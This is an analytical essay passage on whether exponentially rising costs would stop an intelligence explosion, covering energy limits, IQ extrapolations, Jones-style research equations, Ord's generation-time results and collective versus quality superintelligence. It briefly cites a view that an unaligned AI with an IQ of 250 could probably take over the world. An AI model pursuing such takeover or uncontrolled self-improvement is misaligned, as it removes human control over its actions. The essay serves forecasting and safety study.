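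Another commenter claimed that a computer could be 10,000 times less efficient than the brain and still cost less to power than the minimum wage in many countries. Such a computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so the claim holds only if electricity is cheaper. At the same ten-cent price, a computer 1,000 times less efficient would cost $2 an hour to power.

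An objector replied that the calculation leaves out evolution. A child inherits about 700 megabytes of DNA, which natural selection refined over millions of years in a process that used an enormous amount of energy. Nobody knows how much of a 20-year-old's intelligence comes from that inheritance and how much from the 3 MWh. The commenter who had brought up the brain answered that writing 700 megabytes at about 10⁻²¹ joules per bit takes around six picojoules. Evolution may have used many exajoules (10¹⁸ joules each) to find what to write, but hippke's argument was about the minimum energy physically required for a given level of intelligence, and the energy used in the search doesn't change that minimum.

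The answer succeeds against a claim about physical limits, but it is weaker as a forecast because AI developers don't have the equivalent of those 700 megabytes and have to search for it. They needn't use as many resources as evolution did, since engineers can test designs deliberately and keep the results, but the brain doesn't show how many they will need. It does show that the cost of reaching human level could fall a long way. Matching the brain's efficiency would reduce C₀ by a factor of thousands, enough to offset the cost increase from three or four increments at b = 10.

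The brain isn't at the physical limit either. At body temperature, the Landauer limit would allow the brain's 20 watts to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Using a simple model in which each neuron loses about one bit whenever it fires, Sandberg estimates that the whole brain loses only about 10¹¹ bits per second. By that estimate, the brain uses about 11 orders of magnitude more energy than the limit requires. He also gives estimates that put the brain much closer to the limit, because they treat each synapse as performing a detailed calculation.

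The brain shows that human intelligence can run on 20 watts, but it gives no evidence about b above the human level, and the next step up might still take far more power. At the brain's efficiency, though, one terawatt would run 50 billion brains, so a system that needed somewhat more power than a brain would be easy to supply.

### Scaling up from a brain simulation

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan also start from the brain and reach the opposite conclusion. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that superintelligence is possible in principle but highly unlikely on present semiconductors, because it would need far more power than any country has. They propose what they call the Erasi equation:

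E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one brain, which they take as 12 watts. The factor f is how much less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of people whose combined performance the system must exceed, and s is the margin by which it must do so. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

Nearly everything depends on f. Stiefel and Coggan take it from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates brain tissue in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts. Scaled up to the number of neurons in a human brain, that becomes 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue, so they multiply by 30,000 and get f = 2.7 × 10¹³. With G = 1, a superintelligence needs 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. With G at eight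 billion, it needs 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. (Their inputs actually give an f about four times smaller, since 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10⁸ and they print 9 × 10⁸.)

But simulating a brain in molecular detail may be the least efficient way to do what a brain does. It is like estimating a pocket calculator's power consumption from the power needed to simulate every electron in it. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection and allow that a less literal copy of the brain might be 1,000 times more efficient. They still assert, without really showing it, that any system as intelligent as a human must carry out the same amount of computation, and they reject the idea that clever code could manage with less.

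Sandberg had criticized this kind of reasoning seven years earlier, in response to the physicist Lawrence Krauss's claim that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg replied that assuming some number of operations per second for the brain and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". Published estimates of the brain's capacity differ enormously. The median of one collection he cites is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which would require 100 kilowatts at 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, Forethought's estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime of learning, spread over 20 years, implies only about 160 watts. The Blue Brain figures, corrected for speed, imply 81 terawatts for one brain.

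The level of detail accounts for much of this. Simulating a millisecond of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1,200 operations with a standard model and 13 with a simplified one. Sandberg thinks specialised hardware could save another one or two orders of magnitude. A machine can also do a task with far less computation by using a different method from the brain's. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, with billions of neurons firing throughout, while a computer does it almost instantly with very few operations. Sandberg thinks the brain's energy use shows only that a system that efficient can exist, and that machines might use far less energy or far more to do the same work.

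The choice of G also matters. Superintelligence has to far exceed the best humans, but it doesn't have to outperform all eight billion people combined. Just matching all of them would take 800 terawatts at 100 kilowatts per brain, but only 1.3 terawatts at 160 watts per brain.

Their margin of 3 is also hard to reconcile with exponential cost. If tripling the computation is enough to get from a chimpanzee to a human, then b is only 3 for an increment as large as the gap between fishing for termites and spaceflight. A commenter under hippke's post made a similar point about gorillas, which have 56% as many cortical neurons as humans, though a human is far more than twice as useful economically. But brain size is too crude a measure to determine b, as it was with Gwern's mice, cats and elephants.

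Physics does rule out a literal singularity, in which growth becomes infinite. In another post on the energy needs of a singularity, Sandberg notes that nothing expands faster than light and that matter can store only a finite amount of information. The information available to an expanding civilisation therefore grows at most as the fourth power of time. If computing grew at the same rate and b were 10, each doubling of elapsed time would add 1.2 increments of capability. Capability would keep rising for as long as expansion continued, but ever more slowly.

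### An IQ ceiling for the solar system

A 2026 LessWrong essay converts the remaining orders of magnitude into intelligence by estimating that each order of magnitude of effective training compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. AI's success rate on a typical benchmark climbs from below 10% to above 90% over roughly one order of magnitude of effective compute. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ test question correctly climbs from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. The estimate assumes that these two climbs are equivalent.

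Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would then take 18 orders of magnitude. The author thinks that computers powered by the whole Sun could offer about 25 orders of magnitude more computing power than today's stock of AI chips, worth 1,000 to 1,500 points. With better algorithms, the author guesses, the ceiling for the solar system is near IQ 2000. On the same scale, the 9.3 orders of magnitude from a terawatt-year would be worth about 470 points, or 230 to 930 across the author's range.

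An IQ of 2000 is meaningless under the usual definition, which ranks people against one another. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more, and the highest scorer among eight billion people would get about 195. A score of 2000 would be nearly 127 standard deviations above average, a level that fewer than one person in 10³⁰⁰⁰ would reach.

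The essay avoids this problem by using item response theory, which places questions and people on one scale according to who can answer what. The scale could in principle extend upwards, as chess ratings do, if people kept adding harder questions and finding systems that could answer some of them. But the author says the two kinds of IQ agree closely only between about 70 and 145, and that good data run out above 145. The estimate of 2000 extrapolates a relationship observed over 75 points to a range about 25 times as wide.

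Converting IQ to compute is doubtful even within the human range. On the author's figures, people with IQs of 55 and 145 should differ by almost two orders of magnitude in effective compute, yet human brains vary far less than that in size and energy use. The author suggests that some brains use better algorithms or devote more of their neurons to abstract thought. If so, a difference of 90 points takes almost no extra energy, which is the reverse of what the cost argument needs. A commenter objected that the benchmark curves reflect design choices, because researchers don't publish tests that AI has already mastered, and they pick questions hard enough that AI won't master them soon. In one project that gives AI models IQ questions kept offline, scores rose by only 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew by about an order of magnitude a year. The author treats this as a lower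 bound, because AI is much better at some kinds of question than others.

Even if the ceiling is correct, it gives little reason to hope that superintelligence will stall at a harmless level. The author expects a system 100 points ahead of its rival to win reliably in any contest decided by intelligence, and thinks an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if people failed to align it with human values. At 50 points per order of magnitude, a 100-point lead requires two orders of magnitude, and the terawatt-year allows nine.

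### Lawrence's inaccessible game

None of these arguments has a law that connects intelligence to energy. Lawrence (2025) tries to build the foundations for one in *The Inaccessible Game*, which describes an abstract system that no outside observer can measure. Three of its four axioms come from earlier mathematicians, who proved that those three make entropy the only consistent measure of lost information. The fourth, which is Lawrence's own, isolates the system from observation. With some further requirements, it implies that the entropies of the individual variables always add up to the same total.

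For example, if two coins always land the same way up, each coin alone has one bit of uncertainty, but the pair also has only one, because seeing one coin reveals the other. If they land independently, each still has one bit and the pair has two. The individual entropies add up to two bits in both cases, but the joint entropy rises from one bit to two as the correlation disappears. Lawrence writes this relationship as I + H = C, where I measures correlation, H is the joint entropy and C is constant. He then postulates that the system always increases H as fast as this constraint allows.

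From these assumptions he derives equations of motion with a reversible part and an irreversible part, resembling a framework physicists use for systems out of equilibrium. He also shows that, under certain conditions and for very large numbers of variables, his conserved quantity behaves like energy. Landauer's limit then follows. Erasing a bit lowers one variable's entropy, so the entropies of the others must rise to compensate. The reversible part can only move the information elsewhere, where somebody could in principle recover it. Erasing it permanently requires the irreversible part, which dissipates energy.

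This is a new route to a known result, and Lawrence acknowledges its gaps. He restricts the system to one convenient family of probability distributions and has not proved that his axioms require it. His equations reproduce the full structure of the physicists' framework only in symmetrical cases. The 2025 paper also leaves the starting state unexplained, because that state would need variables that are uncertain individually but certain together, which ordinary probability forbids. A sequel, *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2026), solves this by switching to the entropy used in quantum mechanics, which allows such states when particles are entangled. In the blog post announcing the first paper, Lawrence wrote that he had probably misunderstood many things and made some clumsy mathematical errors, though he hoped the foundation was solid.

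The 2025 paper's results concern the energy needed to erase a bit. Its main text doesn't discuss superintelligence, and the results don't yet bear on it. To rule out a superintelligence, or a runaway process that leads to one, somebody would also have to prove how many bits a given level of intelligence must erase.

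## What growth models say about self-improvement at exponential cost

Even if nobody finds a law connecting intelligence to energy, each increment of capability might take several times as much research as the last. Self-improvement could still speed up, because each increment also makes the AI a better or faster researcher. It would speed up if the AI's research output grew faster than the amount of research each new increment requires.

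In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the crux of Good's argument as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, an AI that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than the best one its designer could design.

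The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, since gains of 10% per generation produce a hundredfold increase in 49 generations. But the gains might halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and never total more than about 21%. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects on design, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this one example comes from the start of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers's defence fails because it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. The thesis also leaves out how long each design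 takes and how much computing it uses.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the importance of time with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction grows exponentially if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and took two minutes to double its output because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. With the same k, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second if all the neutrons had emerged immediately.

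Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for self-improving AI, which he compares to k below 1, slightly above 1 and far above 1. The first, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", is the outcome that follows from the cost argument. If performance grows only as the logarithm of the work invested, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains ln(1,000), or 6.908. If it adds that gain to its work and tries again, it gets ln(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds barely change the figure.

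But this calculation counts a gain of 6.9 increments as 6.9 extra units of work. If each increment doubled the AI's research speed, 6.9 increments would multiply its work by about 120. The AI's output and the resources needed for each increment would then both grow exponentially, and either could grow faster.

Yudkowsky also gives evidence for the other two futures. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, which suggests a k slightly above 1. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence don't always become exponentially harder. He admits that this account of evolution is extremely oversimplified, and the time evolution took may be a poor guide to the resources engineers will need. He wanted people to write their assumptions about returns as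 formulas so that they could be tested against evidence.

### The research equation

Economists already had a suitable formula. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth in a world where new ideas become harder to find:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In models of AI research, A is usually the efficiency of AI software, or the research labour it provides per unit of compute. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The duplication parameter λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time repeat some of one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much. The difficulty parameter β measures how fast improvements become harder to find.

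Exponential cost is easier to see on a logarithmic scale. Let I = ln A, so that each unit of I multiplies efficiency by e, or about 2.72. Then

dI/dt = (1/A) × dA/dt = δ L^λ e^(−βI)

If L is fixed, each one-unit increment of I takes e^β times as long as the last, and therefore e^β times as much effort. This is exponential cost with b = e^β. If β is 0.5, b is 1.65, and the eleventh increment takes about 150 times as much effort as the first. A fixed human workforce would therefore make slower and slower progress, with I growing as the logarithm of time. A laboratory that hired more people to stay on schedule would face a higher b, e^(β/λ), because the extra people would duplicate some of the work.

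Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the amount of AI labour is then the compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

or, on the logarithmic scale,

dI/dt = δ C^λ e^((λ−β)I)

Each increment still multiplies the effort needed for the next by e^β. But it also multiplies the rate at which the AI can supply effort by e^λ, after allowing for duplication. If λ is larger than β, each increment takes less time than the one before.

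To compare the possibilities, choose units so that δC^λ = 1, and start at I = 0. If λ = β, then I = t. Otherwise,

I = −ln(1 − (λ−β)t) / (λ−β)

| λ − β | I at t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 7.7 | infinite at t = 3.3 | |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 11.4 |

When λ exceeds β by 0.3, each increment takes 26% less time than the last, and the formula gives an infinite I at a finite date. When β exceeds λ by 0.3, each increment takes 35% longer than the last, and I grows only as the logarithm of time. When the two are equal, every increment takes the same time.

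The research effort needed per increment rises exponentially in all three cases. For example, if β were 0.5 in every row of the table and λ were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, each increment would take 65% more research effort than the last, whether progress was accelerating, steady or slowing down.

Forethought roughly estimated the remaining room for better software at 12 orders of magnitude, which is 27.6 on this scale. If t is in years, the accelerating curve reaches that level just before its asymptote at 3.3 years, the steady curve takes 27.6 years, and the slowing curve takes about 13,000. The slowing curve has no ceiling, unlike the curves from Naam's recurrence, but its last few increments take a very long time.

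How steeply costs rise still matters. Since λ can't exceed 1, progress on fixed compute can accelerate only if β is below 1, meaning each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much effort as the one before. If each doubling took ten times as much, β would be about 3.3, and self-improvement would slow drastically even without any duplication. So a proof that costs are exponential wouldn't settle the question, but good measurements of λ and β, both still uncertain, might largely answer it.

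If β exceeds λ but compute grows exponentially at a rate g instead of staying fixed, I eventually grows linearly, at λg/(β−λ) per unit of time, rather than as the logarithm of time. In Jones's similar explanation of past technological growth, ideas became harder to find, but technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and more people found more ideas. However, the equation counts all of C as labour, although AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow them down even if λ exceeds β.

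### More labour or more intelligence

These curves are about efficiency, so they don't show AI becoming more intelligent. If A increases a thousandfold, the same computers can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, or run them faster, but each researcher may be no more capable. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" and says an actual intelligence explosion remains to be modelled.

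He suggests that the model gives roughly a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent at any point, and the best strategy presumably involves some of both. This is reasonable if the rest of the model is right, but the model assumes that AI can already do all of the research. While people still do an essential part of it, adding AI labour may speed up the whole process much less.

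Chalmers says an intelligence explosion needs a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that increasing it proportionately increases the ability to create systems with more of it. For people to care about the result, that capacity also has to be linked to others, such as the ability to do science. Programming ability, for example, might be self-amplifying without bringing much ability to solve social problems. Chalmers expects enough of these links to make any explosion interesting, but calls their extent an open question.

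Better software efficiency could lead to more intelligent models if developers used the extra effective compute to train them. Ord doubts that this would work everywhere. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and he thinks progress may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited effective compute. A very large number of AI researchers might also achieve together what none could alone. The research equation accounts for collective work only through λ, which sets how much extra research a larger workforce produces. It doesn't show whether that workforce could solve a problem too hard for any single member.

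### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the research equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this results from the form of the equation, and that accelerating growth does not always lead to one. The equation makes the rate of improvement proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β, but other relationships are possible.

A curve reaches infinity on a finite date if the times taken by its successive tenfold increases add up to a finite total. If dA/dt = A^1.3, as in the accelerating case above, each tenfold increase in A takes half as long as the one before, so the total is finite. If dA/dt = A, every tenfold increase takes the same time, so the total is infinite.

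Ord points to a kind of growth between these two. If dA/dt = A log A, each tenfold increase takes less time than the last, but the times shrink so slowly that their total is infinite. A grows doubly exponentially, as e^(e^t), which eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. This might happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this formula, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

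In a continuous model, though, this gap is narrow. Ord concedes that even a little duplication or rising difficulty could push growth out of it, and that the gap would be only an interesting footnote if real improvements were continuous.

### Why the time per round matters

In practice, improvements come in rounds. Somebody has to find an idea, test it and build it into a new system before that system can use it to find the next idea. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. That delay is too short to notice, but a round of AI development can take months.

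If every round takes the same time, infinity is out of reach. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Take the accelerating case with λ − β = 0.3 again, and suppose that each round lasts one unit of time and that its improvements take effect only at the end. Efficiency then follows

A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n^1.3

The continuous version reached infinity at t = 3.3. In this version, I is 2.4 after three rounds, 4.9 after five and 19.3 after ten. It eventually rises by about 30% per round, so A grows doubly exponentially. Accelerating improvement normally produces this result here, whereas in the continuous models the result occurred only in a narrow range of cases.

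An asymptote is possible only if the rounds become shorter, and they have to shrink towards zero fast enough. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, add up to an infinite time. Rounds lasting ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16 of a year add up to one year, so infinitely many of them would fit into it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, T_n, and proves that A has an asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

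- The sum of all the generation times T_n is finite.
- The sum of all the improvements ΔA_n is infinite.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the nth round lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast, but the rounds take infinitely long in total, so there is no asymptote. If the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, infinitely many rounds take about 100 times as long as the first round, and A reaches infinity within that time.

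The size of each improvement therefore hardly affects whether growth has an asymptote, as long as improvements don't shrink too quickly. In an older scenario, for example, AI researchers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers adds that, physical limits aside, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years if each new generation were also just 10% more intelligent.

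Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time here. If each round took a year but brought a much larger improvement than the last, A's average doubling time would shrink towards zero, yet there would be no asymptote because there would still be only one round a year. Generation time also matters separately from k, as Fermi's reactor shows: it doubled slowly because of the delay between rounds, not because k was different.

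Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest improvement loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. He gives no measurements of how far the slower loops could shrink. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

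### What taking a logarithm does

Measuring capability on a logarithmic scale, as in the cost argument, changes the shape of most growth curves. It doesn't rule out an explosion, because a curve that goes to infinity in finite time still does so on a logarithmic scale.

| Efficiency, A | ln A | Logarithm of ln A |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 0.3t)^3.33 | slows down | slows down even more |
| e^t | rises in a straight line | slows down |
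| e^(e^t) | grows exponentially | rises in a straight line |
| (1 − 0.3t)^(−3.33) | infinite at t = 3.3 | infinite at t = 3.3 |

The first, second and fourth rows are the three cases of the research equation. The same progress can look explosive, steady or sluggish depending on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a player's strength. Four hundred extra points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, ignoring draws, so, as Ord notes, progress that looks linear in ratings is exponential in those odds.

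Chalmers recognised the same problem in his own argument. If the proportionality thesis holds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic scale. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our intuitive idea of intelligence. This avoids an empty dispute about units, but the conclusion then depends on intuitions few people have about what it means for one mind to be 10% more intelligent than another.

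If effective compute rose towards infinity as a date approached, capability would too, even if it grew only as the logarithm of effective compute. This is because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Capability's rise would just take longer to look dramatic. In the accelerating case, I is 7.7 when a tenth of the time remains, and each further tenfold reduction in the remaining time adds 7.7.

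A scale with a maximum, such as success rate, behaves differently. If an AI made one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000, its average number of tasks between mistakes could go to infinity while its success rate only reached 100%. Ord gives a similar warning about the task horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need. An infinite task horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the AI might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

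### Where the models stop working

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, but the formulas could still describe a large part of the process. In the accelerating case, if t is in years, then one week before the asymptote I reaches about 17 and efficiency has increased roughly 29-million-fold. If no round could take less than a week, growth would have to stop following the curve by then at the latest, but the curve would already have described a very large increase in efficiency.

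He thinks it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases. Human research first improves AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times stop falling, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, A approaches some maximum and levels off. On the logarithmic scale, A follows a gentle straight line that bends upwards into a steep one and then flattens.

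The maximum might come well before the limits of physics. AI could run out of useful training data, or of improvements to neural networks, without finding anything better. The research equation can't represent this, because in it difficulty rises at the same rate forever without ever making progress impossible. Ord points out that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a maximum. So the equation doesn't refute the claim that self-improvement stalls early, but exponential cost alone doesn't establish it either.

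Observing an explosion in progress might not show whether its growth curve has an asymptote. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), which grows faster than an exponential but has no asymptote. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can provide some evidence but cannot confirm or rule out an asymptote, because its existence depends on the curve's whole future course.

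Small errors also matter near the boundary between cases. In the continuous model, I at t = 10 is 11.2 if λ − β is 0.02 and 9.1 if it is −0.02. Noisy data might not distinguish the two curves, yet the first reaches infinity at t = 50, when the second has reached only 34.7.

An asymptote is also a poor test of whether self-improvement would be important or dangerous. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

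## Why many cooperating systems might avoid the cost

A laboratory that wants research done ten times faster could run many copies of its current AI instead of building a more intelligent one. The main reply to the cost argument is that, contrary to its fifth premise, many cheaper systems could do what one unaffordable system would do. A system n increments above today's level costs C₀ × bⁿ, whereas N systems at today's level cost at most N × C₀. At b = 10, the price of a system six increments better would buy a million of today's systems.

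It would buy more than a million if much of C₀ is the cost of training. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can spread that cost over any number of systems, so an extra copy needs only inference compute. Human experts can't be copied this way. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, considers copying central to an explosion, because an AI that became a world expert could immediately be copied to make a community of experts. Loosemore concedes that this would start slowly if each copy needed a supercomputer, since people could build perhaps hundreds of those in a couple of years but probably not a million.

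However, using many cooperating systems saves money only if the number needed grows more slowly than bⁿ. That depends on how the systems work together.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in many fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

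The reply requires only a collective superintelligence, but a collective is good mainly at tasks that people can split up. Someone who thinks and works ten times as fast can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner. The summary therefore suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could. A group might still have an advantage if its members know different things and approach a problem differently.

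Quality is harder to replace. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, so in principle time can make up for a lack of quality. But at one step per second, the person would need about 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps per second does in one second. Somebody would also have to write the program, and a thousand people may do no better than one if none of them could think of it alone.

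Bostrom argued that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". But if the cost of quality rises exponentially, a collective that wants to build a quality superintelligence faces the same cost as anyone else, unless it finds a design that lowers C₀ or b.

### What human science achieved with the same brains

Human science is the best existing example of collective ability. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with nearly unchanged brains. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian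 scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their role in the economy, but the system he worked in could do more than he could. Evans and his colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with AI agents that copy themselves, divide up tasks and recombine the results, and they call the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong".

The history supports the claim by Evans and his co-authors that groups can far exceed their members, but it doesn't support their confidence that a single mind won't do the same. Chimpanzees also live in groups, and they haven't developed writing or science, so the quality of the individual brain must matter too. Evans and his co-authors also don't estimate how many agents it would take to match a better single system.

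A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* tried to measure how science scales with the number of scientists, using four lists of significant advances, and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of journals rose by about the same factor, and if the number of scientists did too, the total rate of significant advances did not rise. The commenter hadn't published the data, and lists of great discoveries may include only a limited number per generation. But if the finding is right, human science is a collective that needed exponentially more scientists to keep advancing at a steady rate, and it sustained that rate for two centuries because its workforce doubled every 15 to 20 years.

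The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that scientists can't read most of what their colleagues publish, so adding more scientists accomplishes almost nothing. Another participant, who had done experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene paper described a fairly simple device and led to a Nobel Prize. Several years later, a publishable experiment required stacking graphene and boron nitride, placing wires at exact points and then destroying the material underneath, all without leaving a rough surface. The commenter's theory also seemed to imply that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep up its present rate of progress, which this participant doubted.

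These explanations have different implications for AI. In the research equation, poor organisation means a low λ (the duplication parameter), which AI systems might raise by reading everything and sharing results instantly. A lack of easy discoveries means a high β, which would slow AI systems down as much as people. Another participant knew of no readily available evidence that could distinguish between the explanations.

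### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per attempt, p | Attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 |

When p is small, the number of attempts needed is about 0.69/p. If each step up in difficulty divides p by a constant factor, the number of copies needed rises exponentially with difficulty. Repeated attempts don't avoid exponential cost, although they may lower its growth rate.

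The same thing happens across a set of problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why a model's chance of failing a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while its average over a benchmark improves much more slowly. As attempts increase, the average depends more on problems that a single attempt almost never solves. If there are enough of these, the average failure rate eventually falls only as k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts per problem. Each halving of the failure rate then takes four times as many attempts at α = 0.5, and about ten times as many at α = 0.3. If each halving counts as one increment, the cost is exponential with b = 2^(1/α).

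The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems it tries. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, 69 attempts at each will solve about half of them. But if it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99, 69 attempts are no better than one. Copies of the same model have the same gaps in their training, so their performance probably lies between these two cases.

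A checker also has to pick out the right answer. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance, p, of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. From 1,000 attempts, it will accept on average one right answer and ten wrong ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to spend a fixed budget on repeated attempts, finds that the method keeps its advantage if the checker's rates of false acceptance and false rejection add up to less than 1. This checker easily meets that condition, yet about 91% of the answers it accepts are wrong. As problems get harder and p falls, the checker has to become more accurate.

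A computer that verifies proofs is close to a perfect checker, and good software tests can be nearly as useful. A business strategy has no such test, so a group might have to vote on it or average its members' estimates. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* cites a 1924 study by Gordon, who found that averaging a group's guesses of an object's weight gave better results than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better. Averaging helps because it cancels random errors, but it doesn't cancel shared ones. If the errors of any two guesses have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand guesses is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Averaging a million would make almost no difference.

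### Dividing the problem

A lock with 40 switches, each either up or down, has 2⁴⁰ possible settings, or about 1.1 trillion, and only one opens it. A thousand systems could search the settings a thousand times faster than one, but each additional switch would double the number of systems needed to finish in the same time.

Now suppose there are four separate locks with ten switches each, and each lock opens when its own ten are set correctly. The search takes at most 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 tries, about 268 million times fewer than for a single lock with forty switches. This avoids the exponential growth, but nearly all of the saving comes from dividing the problem, because a single system could work through the four locks one after another in the same 4,096 tries. Using four systems makes the search only four times faster.

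Real problems seldom divide into fully independent parts. Suppose four of the 40 switches affect every lock, and the other 36 divide into four groups of nine. For each of the 16 settings of the common switches, a system has to search all four groups, which takes up to 16 × 4 × 2⁹ = 32,768 tries. With 20 common switches and four groups of five, the maximum is about 134 million. The number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of common switches, so how much it helps to divide a problem depends on how much its parts affect one another.

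Loosemore thinks so many questions in AI research are separable that AI systems would rarely have to wait for one another. This is partly right, since one group can improve chips while another improves training methods. But the best training method can depend on the chips and the data, so these problems are not fully separable. Dividing a problem well can also take most of the effort. Once a mathematician has broken a proof into smaller results, colleagues can prove them separately, but choosing the right results may take more insight than proving them.

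### Specialists and shared results

Systems can also specialise. Drexler proposed that general intelligence could consist of many narrower AI services, including some that pass each task to a suitable specialist and some that develop new specialists when none exists. Recursive self-improvement would then happen across research and development as a whole, rather than inside one system that rewrites itself.

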